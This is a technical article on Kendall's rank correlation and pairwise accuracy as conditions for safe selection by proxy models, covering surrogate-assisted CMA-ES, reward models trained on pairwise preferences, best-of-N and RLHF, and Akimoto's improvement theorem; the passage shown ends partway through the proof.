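# Kendall rank correlation as a condition for safe selection, and what it implies for reward models trained on pairwise preferences

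## What do Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy measure?

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ (tau), measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced it in 1938. People who optimise with an approximate measure of quality now use it to check whether that measure puts candidates in roughly the right order.

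When the true objective, the quantity people want to improve, is slow or impossible to compute, they need an approximate measure, called a proxy. For example, an engineer may want a wing with low drag, but each drag value takes hours to simulate. An evolutionary algorithm may need thousands of these values, because it draws a batch of candidates at random, ranks them, and draws the next batch closer to the better-ranked ones. A common remedy is to fit a fast approximation to the values already known and rank most candidates with that. In evolutionary search, such a proxy is usually called a surrogate. *Monotone Improvement of Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms with a Surrogate Function* (Akimoto, 2022) studies this practice for CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution. CMA-ES uses only the candidates' ranking,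 not their values, so a surrogate that ranks them exactly as the true objective does would leave the search unchanged.

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They want good answers, but no formula computes how good an answer is, and people cannot read every answer. So developers train a second model, the reward model, as a proxy that scores each answer, and they return or reinforce the answers that score highest. By convention, the true objective is written f in evolutionary search, where lower is better, and r* for language model outputs, where higher is better.

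Selection by a proxy is "safe", in the sense relevant to τ, if it does not make the true objective worse on average. For an evolutionary algorithm that minimizes f, a step is safe if the expected value of f is no higher under the new sampling distribution than under the old one. Picking one answer out of several is safe if the pick is on average at least as good as a random answer from the same model. Selection can be safe in this sense and still harm people, for example if the true objective is the persuasiveness of phishing emails.

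### Counting pairs

Take n candidates and score each of them with both the true objective and the proxy. They form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the proxy and the true objective put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite order. Write n_c and n_d for the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. If no two candidates have equal scores, the sample τ is

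τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Ties need a correction, because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant and pulls this ratio towards zero. Let n₀ = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of all pairs, n_a the number of pairs tied on the true objective and n_b the number tied on the proxy. The version that Akimoto uses, which statisticians call τ-b, is

τ-b = (n_c − n_d) / √((n₀ − n_a)(n₀ − n_b)).

Suppose a proxy gives the two worst of five candidates the same score and orders everything else correctly. Nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is tied. The uncorrected ratio, τ-a, is 0.9, and τ-b is 9/√90, or about 0.95. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, recommends τ-b for data with ties because τ-a may understate the agreement.

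Sample τ describes the candidates at hand. Theorems about selection usually concern the population τ, which belongs to the whole distribution from which the candidates come. Draw two candidates independently from that distribution. Population τ is the probability that they form a concordant pair minus the probability that they form a discordant pair. For a surrogate g of an objective f, and independent draws X and X′,

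τ = P[(f(X) − f(X′))(g(X) − g(X′)) > 0] − P[(f(X) − f(X′))(g(X) − g(X′)) < 0].

We can't observe this number directly, but when there are no ties, the sample τ is an unbiased estimate of it. The estimate is noisy when the sample is small. If a proxy is unrelated to the true objective, the sample τ of five candidates has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.41, so a value of 0.4 can easily occur by chance. With a hundred candidates, the standard deviation is 0.07. This noise affects users of evolutionary algorithms who trust a surrogate only when its τ is above some threshold. Akimoto mentions a moving average over iterations as one way to reduce the noise.

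Two other quantities carry the same information in a form that is easier to read. The discordance rate is the probability that a random pair is discordant. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly. Without ties every pair is one or the other, so the two add up to 1, and τ is their difference. Solving the two equations gives

discordance rate = (1 − τ)/2,

pairwise accuracy = (1 + τ)/2.

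A proxy that orders 75% of pairs correctly therefore has τ = 0.5. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to τ = 0.8, 60% to τ = 0.2, and 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, to τ = 0. The same level of agreement tends to look better as an accuracy than as a τ, which matters when comparing results from evolutionary search, usually reported as τ, with results for reward models, usually reported as accuracy.

When there are ties, the identities depend on how tied pairs are counted, and papers count them differently. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge research ideas, gives half a point for a pair on which the model's scores are equal. Under that rule the second identity still holds with τ-a in place of τ, because C + T/2 = (1 + C − D)/2, where C, D and T are the shares of concordant, discordant and tied pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues,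 2025) counts a pair as correct only if the score difference has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) under the reward model and the true reward. If the true rewards all differ, a reward model that gives every output the same score is therefore 50% accurate by the first rule and 0% accurate by the second. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses an error instead of an accuracy. A reversed pair counts as 1 and a pair tied under only one of the two rewards counts as ½, so without ties the error equals the discordance rate. These differences matter a good deal for a judge that gives grades from 1 to 5, but hardly at all for a reward model that outputs real numbers, since exact ties are then rare.

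### Five outputs, two errors

Suppose five outputs, from best to worst, are A, B, C, D, E. Proxy P ranks them C, A, B, D, E. Two of the ten pairs are discordant, because P puts C above both A and B. Proxy Q ranks them A, B, E, C, D, which also makes two pairs discordant, because Q puts E above both C and D. Both proxies have τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 and a pairwise accuracy of 80%. But selecting the top-ranked output gives the third-best output under P and the best under Q.

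| Proxy's order | Discordant pairs | τ | Pairwise accuracy | Output returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, C, D (Q) | 2 | 0.6 | 80% | best |
| B, A, D, C, E | 2 | 0.6 | 80% | second-best |
| C, A, B, D, E (P) | 2 | 0.6 | 80% | third-best |
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.2 | 60% | worst |

The number of discordant pairs limits how bad the returned output can be. To rank the k-th best output first, a proxy has to place it above k − 1 better ones, and each of these makes a discordant pair. With two discordant pairs, the returned output can be no worse than third best. This limit protects well when there are five candidates and poorly when there are many, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of candidates. If a proxy ranks the worst of 100 outputs first and orders the other 99 perfectly, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are discordant, and τ is still 0.96.

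A low τ can be just as misleading. Akimoto describes a selection rule that keeps the best few candidates and weights them equally, and a surrogate that identifies the right few but reverses the order within both the kept and rejected groups. If the rule keeps three of ten candidates, the 21 pairs that match a kept candidate with a rejected one are concordant, and the other 24 are discordant. τ is then about −0.07, yet the surrogate produces the same update as the true objective.

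Several benchmarks for reward models address this problem by reporting a measure of the top choice alongside pairwise accuracy. *IdeaReward* uses sets of four ideas and checks how often the model gives the best one the highest score, which random scoring would achieve a quarter of the time. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark built around differing user preferences, reports a similar "best-of-N accuracy", the share of cases in which the preferred response scores above all its alternatives. This is stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single response wrongly scored above the preferred one fails the case. Errors in the order of the other responses do not count, so proxy Q would pass this test and proxy P would fail it.

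### The candidates behind the number

Population τ depends on both the proxy and the distribution of candidates, and Akimoto makes this explicit by writing it as a function of the parameters of the sampling distribution. Suppose answers to some question get better as they get longer, up to 300 words, then get worse at the same rate, and the proxy scores length. The proxy has τ = 1 on answers shorter than 300 words and τ = −1 on longer ones. If lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 400 words, the same proxy has τ = 0.75. Although that is fairly high, selecting by the proxy moves the candidates towards answers over 300 words, which it ranks in the wrong order.

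The identity between τ and pairwise accuracy likewise holds only if both refer to the same distribution of pairs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on a reward model that scores camera images of a task in progress, computes them on different pairs. Its pairwise accuracy includes pairs of images from different runs of a task, while its τ considers only consecutive images from the same run, which have closer rewards and are harder to order. The formula above therefore can't convert one figure into the other. Razin and colleagues raise the same issue for language models, where benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of outputs that may differ substantially from those the model in training produces.

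τ also does not measure how far apart the candidates' true scores are. If outputs A to E have true scores of 100, 99, 98, 50 and 0, returning C instead of A loses 2 points. If C's true score were 60, the same mistake would lose 40 points, but τ would still be 0.6. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which deals with learning rewards from unreliable annotators, lists this as a drawback of τ and of plain accuracy, and adds a weighted accuracy in which larger errors count for more. Weighting does not solve the problem at the top of the ranking, though. If each pair counts in proportion to its difference in true score, then with the original scores proxy P reaches 99% and proxy Q only 70%, because Q ranks a worthless output above two much better ones, even though Q returns the better output.

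τ ignores the scale of the scores, which is partly an advantage for selection. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes its mean squared error but none of its choices. In their view, an error measure for selection should not react to changes that leave the ranking alone, and neither their measure nor τ does. They also argue that where people only compare outputs and never measure them, it is unclear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it induces.

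Spearman's ρ (rho), the other common measure of rank agreement, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Because it squares these differences, ρ penalises one long displacement more than several short ones. The order B, A, D, C, E, which consists of two swaps of neighbours, has ρ = 0.8, while P and Q, which each move one output by two places, both have ρ = 0.7. So ρ does not distinguish P from Q either. *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig, 2015) works out which combinations of the two measures are possible for continuous variables. One of the limits is an inequality that Daniels proved in 1950, |3τ − 2ρ| ≤ 1. At τ = 0.6, ρ can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.92, so knowing one measure only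 roughly determines the other. τ is more practical in that it converts directly into the probability of misordering a pair.

### Reward models and selection from a language model

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard construction. The layer turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers train the model on pairwise preferences, which they collect by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which one they prefer. People may also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

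To get from such choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. It says that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

is the logistic function and r_i and r_j are the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed preferences become as likely as possible. For each pair, with r_c the score of the chosen answer and r_r that of the rejected one, this means reducing the loss

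−log σ(r_c − r_r).

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. At equal scores the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Every pair that the model orders against the human choice therefore has a loss of at least log 2, so the average loss divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the share of such pairs. This makes the loss a smooth substitute for counting discordant pairs. Discordant here means that the model's ordering differs from people's choices, which themselves contain errors.

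The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes neither the loss nor any choice among the answers to that prompt, but it would change a τ computed on answers pooled across prompts. For a language model, it therefore makes sense to compute τ or pairwise accuracy for each prompt and then average the results.

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-N, which doesn't require retraining the language model. The literature calls a language model a policy, meaning a distribution over outputs for each prompt. Best-of-N draws N outputs from a fixed reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling. A larger N applies more selection pressure, so the returned output comes from higher in the reward model's ranking.

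One common yardstick for the result is the win rate, the probability that an output of the method is truly better than a random output of the reference policy, with ties counting half. If y comes from the method and y′ from the reference policy,

win rate = P[r*(y) > r*(y′)] + ½ P[r*(y) = r*(y′)].

The reference policy has a win rate of ½ against itself, so by this measure best-of-N is safe if its win rate is at least ½. Sriraman and Block prefer the win rate to the expected value of r* for tasks such as dialogue and creative writing, where evaluators can say which of two texts is better but cannot score either one. The term's meaning varies between papers. *RewardUQ* (2026), for instance, uses "win rate" to mean a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is a property of the proxy and not of the outputs it selects.

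The other main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model itself. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In the last step the model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. As Razin and colleagues write it, the policy π maximises

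(average reward-model score under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ reference policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, and λ sets the price of moving. Best-of-N depends on the reward model only through its ranking, and every output it can return is one that the reference policy produced. RLHF also responds to the sizes of the score differences, about which τ is silent, and it shifts the distribution of outputs at every update, so that a τ measured at the start may no longer hold later in training.

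## How do evolutionary algorithms use rank correlation to decide when to trust a surrogate?

CMA-ES, like RLHF, shifts its distribution of candidates at every update, so its users need a rule for when to rely on a surrogate and when to go back to the true objective. Several versions of CMA-ES base this rule on τ or on the discordance rate.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution with three adjustable parameters. The mean m sets the distribution's centre, the covariance matrix C sets its shape, and the step size σ sets its overall width. Pitra, Koza and colleagues (2022) give pseudocode for the algorithm in *Landscape Analysis for Surrogate Models in the Evolutionary Black-Box Context*. One generation runs as follows.

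1. Draw λ candidates from the Gaussian. Each is m plus σ times a random vector with covariance C.
2. Compute the true objective f for every candidate and sort the candidates from best to worst.
3. Give the best half positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the best candidate.
4. Move the mean to the weighted average of these candidates.
5. Adjust the shape and the width. C stretches along the directions in which the selected candidates lie and in which the mean has been moving. σ grows if the recent moves of the mean add up to a longer path than random moves would, and shrinks if they cancel out.

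For a problem with ten variables, the default is to draw ten candidates and take a weighted average of the best five, with the best one getting 45% of the weight.

The algorithm uses the values of f only for sorting in step 2, so replacing f with f³, or any other increasing transformation of f, leaves the search unchanged if the random draws are the same.

Mean squared error, the usual measure of a regression model, is therefore a poor way to judge a surrogate. Suppose four candidates have true values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A surrogate that predicts 21, 22, 23 and 24 has a mean squared error of 400, but it ranks the candidates correctly, so CMA-ES would make the right update with it. A surrogate that predicts 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 has a mean squared error of only 1.8, but it reverses the order. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation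 Evolution Strategy*, reject squared error for this reason. They cite a 2003 comparison by Yaochu Jin, which found that squared error correlates poorly with a surrogate's ability to pick the right candidates.

The scale of f also changes during a search, but a threshold on τ can stay the same throughout. In a demonstration run that accompanies Hansen's *A Global Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES* (2019), f falls from about 15 to 0.00006 after 900 generations. Prediction errors of 0.01 would hardly matter at the start, but they could scramble the ranking at the end.

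### lq-CMA-ES

Hansen's algorithm, lq-CMA-ES (for "linear-quadratic"), uses a polynomial surrogate that gains terms as data accumulate. According to the documentation of pycma, a Python library for CMA-ES, the algorithm builds a linear model once it has three true evaluations. Later it adds the square of each variable, and finally the products of different variables. For ten variables, these three models have 11, 21 and 66 coefficients. The regression weights the data points by their rank.

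In each generation, lq-CMA-ES draws candidates as usual and then decides how many of them to evaluate truly:

1. Evaluate one candidate with f, add the result to the data and refit the model.
2. Compute τ between the true values and the model's values on recently evaluated points.
3. If τ is at least 0.85, stop evaluating and let CMA-ES rank the population by the model's values.
4. Otherwise evaluate more candidates, refit the model and return to step 2. The number evaluated in this generation grows by a factor of about 1.5 each time, from 1 to 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on.

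If the model never passes the test in a generation, the algorithm evaluates every candidate, as ordinary CMA-ES does. The danger is therefore a bad surrogate that passes, because with one that fails, the algorithm uses no more true evaluations than it would with no surrogate.

A τ of 0.85 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 92.5%. With small populations, the algorithm computes τ on the 15 most recently evaluated points, which form 105 pairs, so the model may misorder at most seven of them. An uninformative model would almost never do this well by chance, because the τ of 15 unrelated points has a standard deviation of only 0.19. However, the algorithm has just fitted the model to data that includes these points. A model with nearly as many coefficients as data points can order the data it was fitted to well but new candidates badly, so τ in this test tends to overstate how well the model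 will order new candidates.

The demonstration run used the ten-variable Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. lq-CMA-ES reached its target after 977 generations of ten candidates each and needed 1,177 true evaluations, about one for every eight candidates. A second run took 942 generations and 1,214 evaluations.

### Surrogates that learn only the order

lq-CMA-ES fits its model to the values of f and uses ranks mainly to check the result. Another approach is to train the surrogate on the order itself. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates*, did this with a ranking support vector machine. The method sorts the evaluated points by f and looks for a smooth function that scores each point at least 1 lower than the next worse one, with a penalty for every shortfall. It compares only neighbours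 in the ranking, so N points give N − 1 constraints instead of N(N − 1)/2. Training a reward model is similar, since the Bradley–Terry loss also penalises a score difference that is too small or has the wrong sign. Because the support vector machine uses nothing but the order, an increasing transformation of f leaves this surrogate unchanged. The same transformation would alter a polynomial fitted to the values.

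Training on the order does not guarantee a better search, though. *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES* (Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear-quadratic regression but fits it to the points' ranks instead of their values. The algorithm beat plain CMA-ES with a few exceptions, but did not fully match lq-CMA-ES, plausibly because ranks discard useful information. Many smooth functions are close to quadratic near their optimum, so a quadratic model can fit their values almost exactly, but the points' ranks do not follow a quadratic. The paper also proposes a variant that handles two surrogates together.

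### Setting how long to use a surrogate

ACM-ES, an algorithm that used the ranking support vector machine of 2010, did not check the surrogate's quality. It was two to four times faster than CMA-ES on some functions, but did worse on the Rastrigin function, which has many local optima. Loshchilov and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the algorithm needed some control to keep an inaccurate surrogate from sending the search in the wrong direction. Their improved version, s*ACM-ES, adjusts how many generations it runs on the surrogate alone.

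After ten initial generations with the true objective, s*ACM-ES repeats a cycle. It trains a surrogate, runs CMA-ES on it for n generations without computing f at all, and then runs one generation with f. The candidates of this last generation serve as a test set, since the surrogate has not been trained on them. The algorithm counts the share e of pairs that the surrogate misorders, which is the discordance rate on this sample, and updates a running average E:

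E ← 0.8 E + 0.2 e.

The next surrogate may run for

n = 20 · (0.45 − E)/0.45

generations, rounded down, and for none if E exceeds 0.45. The algorithm also uses the error to tune the surrogate's settings, such as the number of training points.

| τ | Discordance rate | s*ACM-ES: generations on the surrogate alone | lq-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | uses the surrogate |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 16 | uses the surrogate |
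| 0.6 | 0.2 | 11 | evaluates more candidates |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | evaluates more candidates |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 | evaluates more candidates |

At τ = 0.6, s*ACM-ES runs for 11 generations without any true evaluations, whereas lq-CMA-ES rejects the surrogate. They differ partly because s*ACM-ES tests the surrogate on new candidates, while lq-CMA-ES tests it on points the model has already fitted. The same surrogate would therefore usually get a lower τ in s*ACM-ES.

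On standard test functions with a single optimum and between 2 and 40 variables, s*ACM-ES was two to three times faster than a strong version of CMA-ES. On functions with many optima, it was as good or sometimes better, but the gain was smaller. The best number of surrogate generations varied widely between functions and was zero for the Attractive Sector function.

Repický, Bajer and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models*, applied the same scheme to a Gaussian process, a regression model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They tried three measures of the surrogate's error:

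- the discordance rate, (1 − τ)/2
- a ranking difference, which looks only at the candidates that the surrogate places in the top group, adds up the gaps between their predicted and true ranks, and divides by the largest possible sum
- the KL divergence between two versions of the next Gaussian, one computed from the true values and one from the surrogate's predictions

The ranking difference can distinguish proxies with the same τ. Proxies P and Q from the five-output example both have a discordance rate of 0.2, but if the top group has two members, Q has a ranking difference of 0 because it gets both right, while P has 0.5. The KL divergence is the most relevant measure for CMA-ES because it measures how the errors affect the update. It would be zero in Akimoto's example, where the surrogate picks the right group despite a negative τ.

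In the experiments, however, τ did at least as well as these more specialised measures. Repický and colleagues ran six algorithms on 24 test functions in 2 to 20 dimensions, with 15 runs on each. With ten variables and the larger of two budgets, the versions based on τ and on the ranking difference both had a mean rank of 2.4 out of 6, where 1 is best. The version based on KL divergence had a mean rank of 4.0, slightly worse than plain CMA-ES at 3.8. This may reflect how they scaled the divergence more than the measure itself. KL divergence has no upper limit, so they divided it by the largest value seen so far, and this version then relied on the surrogate more heavily than the others. They had also tuned the settings on half of the functions used in the final comparison. They call the gain from adapting n minor compared with always using the surrogate for one generation at a time.

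### How accurate does a surrogate need to be?

These algorithms differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show how much surrogate accuracy alone matters. Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, isolated its effect with a pseudo-surrogate whose pairwise accuracy they set by hand. It compares two candidates by looking up the true answer and flipping it with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 0.8, it flips one answer in five, which corresponds to τ = 0.6. These look-ups do not count towards the budget of true evaluations.

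They tested accuracies from 0.5 to 1 in an evolutionary algorithm that creates new candidates by crossover and mutation, not in CMA-ES. Each run had a population of 40 and a budget of 2,000 true evaluations. There were six test functions, with 10 or 30 variables, and 21 runs per setting. They compared three ways of using the surrogate:

- Pre-selection: the surrogate compares each new candidate with its parent. The algorithm evaluates those that look better, and replaces the parent only if the true value confirms it.
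- Individual-based: the surrogate sorts parents and new candidates together. The algorithm evaluates the 20 that look best, but others can enter the next population on the surrogate's word alone.
- Generation-based: the population evolves for 30 generations on the surrogate, and the algorithm then evaluates only the candidate that looks best.

| Strategy | Accuracy of 0.5, compared with no surrogate | Higher accuracy |
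|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | about the same | helps all the way to 1 |
| Individual-based | similar or somewhat better on most functions | little gain above 0.7 |
| Generation-based | worse on five of six functions | little gain above 0.8 |

The table shows results for 30 variables. Pre-selection is safe at any surrogate τ because no candidate replaces its parent without a true evaluation. A poor surrogate can make the algorithm discard good candidates, but it cannot make the population worse. The generation-based strategy lacks this protection and suffers most when the surrogate performs no better than chance. It also gains the most from a moderately good surrogate, because it searches for 30 generations per true evaluation. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the generation-based strategy for accuracies from 0.57 to 0.99, the individual-based strategy below that range, and pre-selection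 only for a perfect surrogate.

An accuracy of 0.57 means τ = 0.14, which is close to the point where s*ACM-ES stops using its surrogate and far below the 0.85 threshold of lq-CMA-ES. Real surrogates may need higher accuracy. The pseudo-surrogate errs at random in each comparison, so its errors tend to cancel out, whereas a real surrogate may overrate the same kind of candidate every time and steer the search towards it. But real surrogates could also need less accuracy, because they tend to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a mistake does less harm, while the pseudo-surrogate misorders very unequal candidates as often as nearly equal ones. The study also holds accuracy constant during each run, which Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

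With the generation-based strategy and 30 variables, an accuracy of 0.9 gave the best average result on four of the six functions, ahead of perfect accuracy, although most of these differences from perfect accuracy were not statistically significant. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that occasional errors let worse candidates survive, which keeps the population diverse and may help it escape local optima.

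### A bound on τ for a fixed population

*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Garai and Samui, 2026) focuses on systematic errors, which the pseudo-surrogate lacks. Garai and Samui search for neural networks that can recognise spoken keywords or bird calls and are small enough to run on a microcontroller. Finding out how accurate a candidate network is requires training it fully. Their proxy instead trains it for at most 45 steps on 3% of the data, guided by an already trained "teacher" network, and then measures its accuracy on a separate small sample.

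For a candidate a with true accuracy u(a), they write the measured accuracy as

S(a) = u(a) + B̄ + ξ(a) + Z(a).

B̄ is an error common to all candidates, ξ(a) is an error specific to this candidate and never larger than ξ̄ in size, and Z(a) is sampling noise. Take two candidates whose true accuracies differ by Δ. The common error B̄ cancels when the proxy compares them, and the specific errors can close the gap by at most 2ξ̄. Noise has to make up the rest, t = max(0, Δ − 2ξ̄), before the pair comes out in the wrong order. For that, at least one of the two noise terms must reach t/2. A standard bound on the tails of the noise then limits the probability of a reversed pair to

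q(Δ) = min{1, 2 exp(−n t² / (8(1 − ρ)σ²))},

where n is the size of the evaluation sample, σ² is the variance of a network's correctness on single examples, and ρ is the share of this variance that a balanced choice of examples removes. Since τ equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs, the expected τ is at least 1 minus twice the average of q over all pairs.

For the keyword task, Garai and Samui estimate ξ̄ = 0.018, σ² = 0.096 and ρ = 0.42. With an evaluation sample of 1,000 examples, the proxy has at most a 0.02% chance of reversing the order of two networks whose true accuracies differ by 10 percentage points. If they differ by 5 points, the bound is 1, which gives no guarantee. Below 3.6 points, which is 2ξ̄, even an unlimited sample would not help. The bound is therefore most useful for a varied population and weakens as the search converges on candidates of similar quality.

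They predicted an expected τ of at least 0.60 for keywords and 0.46 for bird calls, and measured 0.74 and 0.62. They also weakened the teacher in two ways. A teacher that was worse for all types of network raised the common error from 0.042 to 0.086, but τ fell only from 0.68 to 0.62. A teacher that was worse for some types of network than for others produced a similar common error of 0.082, but raised the candidate-specific error from 0.021 to 0.061, and τ fell to 0.41. So a proxy's average error is a poor guide to how well it orders candidates, which depends more on whether the error differs between them.

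The theorem covers only the accuracy of one fixed set of candidates, while the full algorithm also weighs memory use and other objectives and selects candidates with a more complicated score. The theorem also doesn't cover a whole search, because a wrong decision in one generation changes which candidates appear in the next. It runs in the opposite direction from Akimoto's theorem, which starts from a given τ and derives an improvement in the true objective. The evidence for the full search comes from five runs rather than from the theorem. The search took 622 seconds on average, compared with 1,390 seconds when every candidate was fully trained, and found a better set of networks for the keyword task by the main measure used.

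### Measuring τ again as the search moves

Pitra and colleagues point out that a surrogate's performance can change during a run because the objective behaves differently in different regions. lq-CMA-ES and s*ACM-ES therefore keep computing f for new candidates as the search moves. lq-CMA-ES does this for at least one candidate in every generation, and s*ACM-ES does it for a whole population after at most 20 generations on the surrogate. If the surrogate has led the search into a region where it ranks candidates badly, the new evaluations lower the measured τ. The algorithm then relies on the surrogate less and uses the same evaluations to train the next surrogate.

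These checks lag behind the search because they use points from earlier generations. The lq-CMA-ES demonstration used about 1.2 true evaluations per generation, so the 15 most recent points came from roughly the last 12 generations. Candidates from different generations usually differ more in f than candidates from the same generation, which makes them easier to order. The measured τ may therefore be higher than the population τ of the current Gaussian.

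s*ACM-ES avoids this by testing on a single generation, but then has less data. Ten candidates give only 45 pairs, and the error of an uninformative surrogate on them has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12. It would fall below the limit of 0.45 about a third of the time. The running average reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04, but it also slows the response. If the error jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 between two checks, the average rises only to 0.18, and the next surrogate may still run for 12 generations.

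A later paper by the same team, *KL-based Control of the Learning Schedule for Surrogate Black-Box Optimization* (2013), describes an algorithm that retrains the surrogate when the Gaussian used for the search has moved too far, in KL divergence, from the one that supplied the training data. Computing this distance requires no evaluations of the true objective, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate ranks candidates less accurately than before, since a surrogate can stay accurate after a large move or fail after a small one.

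Engineers can measure τ again because they can compute f for any candidate, even if each value takes hours. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs and use them to update the reward model during training.

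## What rank correlation has been proved to guarantee improvement in evolutionary search?

No theorem supports a threshold such as the 0.85 used in lq-CMA-ES. In 2022 Akimoto proved the first guarantee of this kind, for a version of CMA-ES. On suitable objectives, each update lowers the true objective on average if τ stays above a certain value. With ten candidates and equal weights on the best five, that value is about 0.999, so the surrogate may misorder only one pair in 2,100. Surrogates that work well in practice often fall far short of this. The requirement is this strict because the theorem covers every possible surrogate, including ones built to fail, and because its proof uses conservative inequalities.

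### The IGO update

The theorem is about information-geometric optimization (IGO), a framework that Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*. IGO keeps a probability distribution over candidates and gradually shifts it towards better ones. The distribution has parameters θ, which for a Gaussian are its mean m and covariance matrix C. Each update has three steps.

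1. Draw λ candidates x₁, …, x_λ from the distribution.
2. Rank them by f and give the k-th best the weight w_k. Better candidates never get less weight than worse ones, and here the weights add up to 1. Write W_i for the weight that x_i receives.
3. Change the parameters to θ + α Δ_f, where Δ_f = Σ W_i ∇̃ ln p(x_i; θ).

Here p is the density of the distribution and α is the learning rate. The symbol ∇̃ stands for the natural gradient, the direction that makes x_i more likely as fast as possible for a given small change in KL divergence. For a Gaussian, the update becomes

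m ← m + α Σ W_i (x_i − m),

C ← C + α Σ W_i ((x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ − C).

At α = 1, the mean moves to the weighted average of the selected candidates, as it does in CMA-ES. This version, the "rank-μ update", leaves out the separate step size σ and the record of past moves. With a surrogate g, the algorithm ranks the candidates by g instead of f, and the rest of the update stays the same. The resulting direction is written Δ_g.

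Akimoto measures progress by J(θ), the expected value of f for a candidate drawn from the distribution. A step counts as an improvement if J falls on average over the random draw of candidates, so an unlucky draw can still raise J.

IGO uses only ranks, but J depends on the values of f, so even selecting by the true ranking can make J worse. Suppose candidates follow a standard normal distribution, and f(x) is −x up to x = 3 but 10,000 beyond it. Most of the better candidates lie to the right, so selection moves the mean to the right. This improves the typical candidate slightly, but J rises because candidates beyond 3, where f is very large, become more likely.

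Quantiles of f do not have this problem. In *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, Akimoto and Ollivier (2012) proved that selection by the true ranking never makes a chosen quantile of f worse if the learning rate is at most 1 and the population is infinite. To prove a result about J with a finite population, Akimoto has to assume that selection by the true ranking would improve J.

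### From a high τ to a lower J

The starting point is an inequality that holds if J is smooth enough:

E[J(θ + αΔ)] − J(θ) ≤ α ∇J·E[Δ] + ½ α² E[ΔᵀHΔ].

The first term is the progress that the slope of J predicts. The second allows for overshooting, with a fixed matrix H that limits how sharply J can curve. Whichever function does the ranking, E[ΔᵀHΔ] is at most a quantity B that depends on the weights and the current distribution. The assumption about the true ranking is then that

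∇J·E[Δ_f] ≤ −βB

for some β > 0 that is the same for every θ. Akimoto also assumes that f and g almost never produce ties, which excludes surrogates that give grades from 1 to 5.

The proof then has four steps.

**1. Split the progress.** The slope term for the surrogate equals the slope term for the true ranking plus an error:

∇J·E[Δ_g] = ∇J·E[Δ_f] + ∇J·E[Δ_g − Δ_f].

The first part is negative by assumption. The surrogate is good enough if the error is smaller in size.

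**2. Bound the error by the difference in weights.** Let p_f(x) be the share of the distribution that is better than x according to f, and p_g(x) the share that is better according to g. A candidate's weight also depends on which others happen to be in the batch, so let u(p) be λ times the weight that a candidate receives on average if a share p of the distribution is better. When the best five of ten get equal weights, u(p) is 2 times the probability that at most four of the nine others are better. It falls from 2 for the best possible candidate to 1 for a median one and 0 for the worst. Let

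K = E[(u(p_g(x)) − u(p_f(x)))²]

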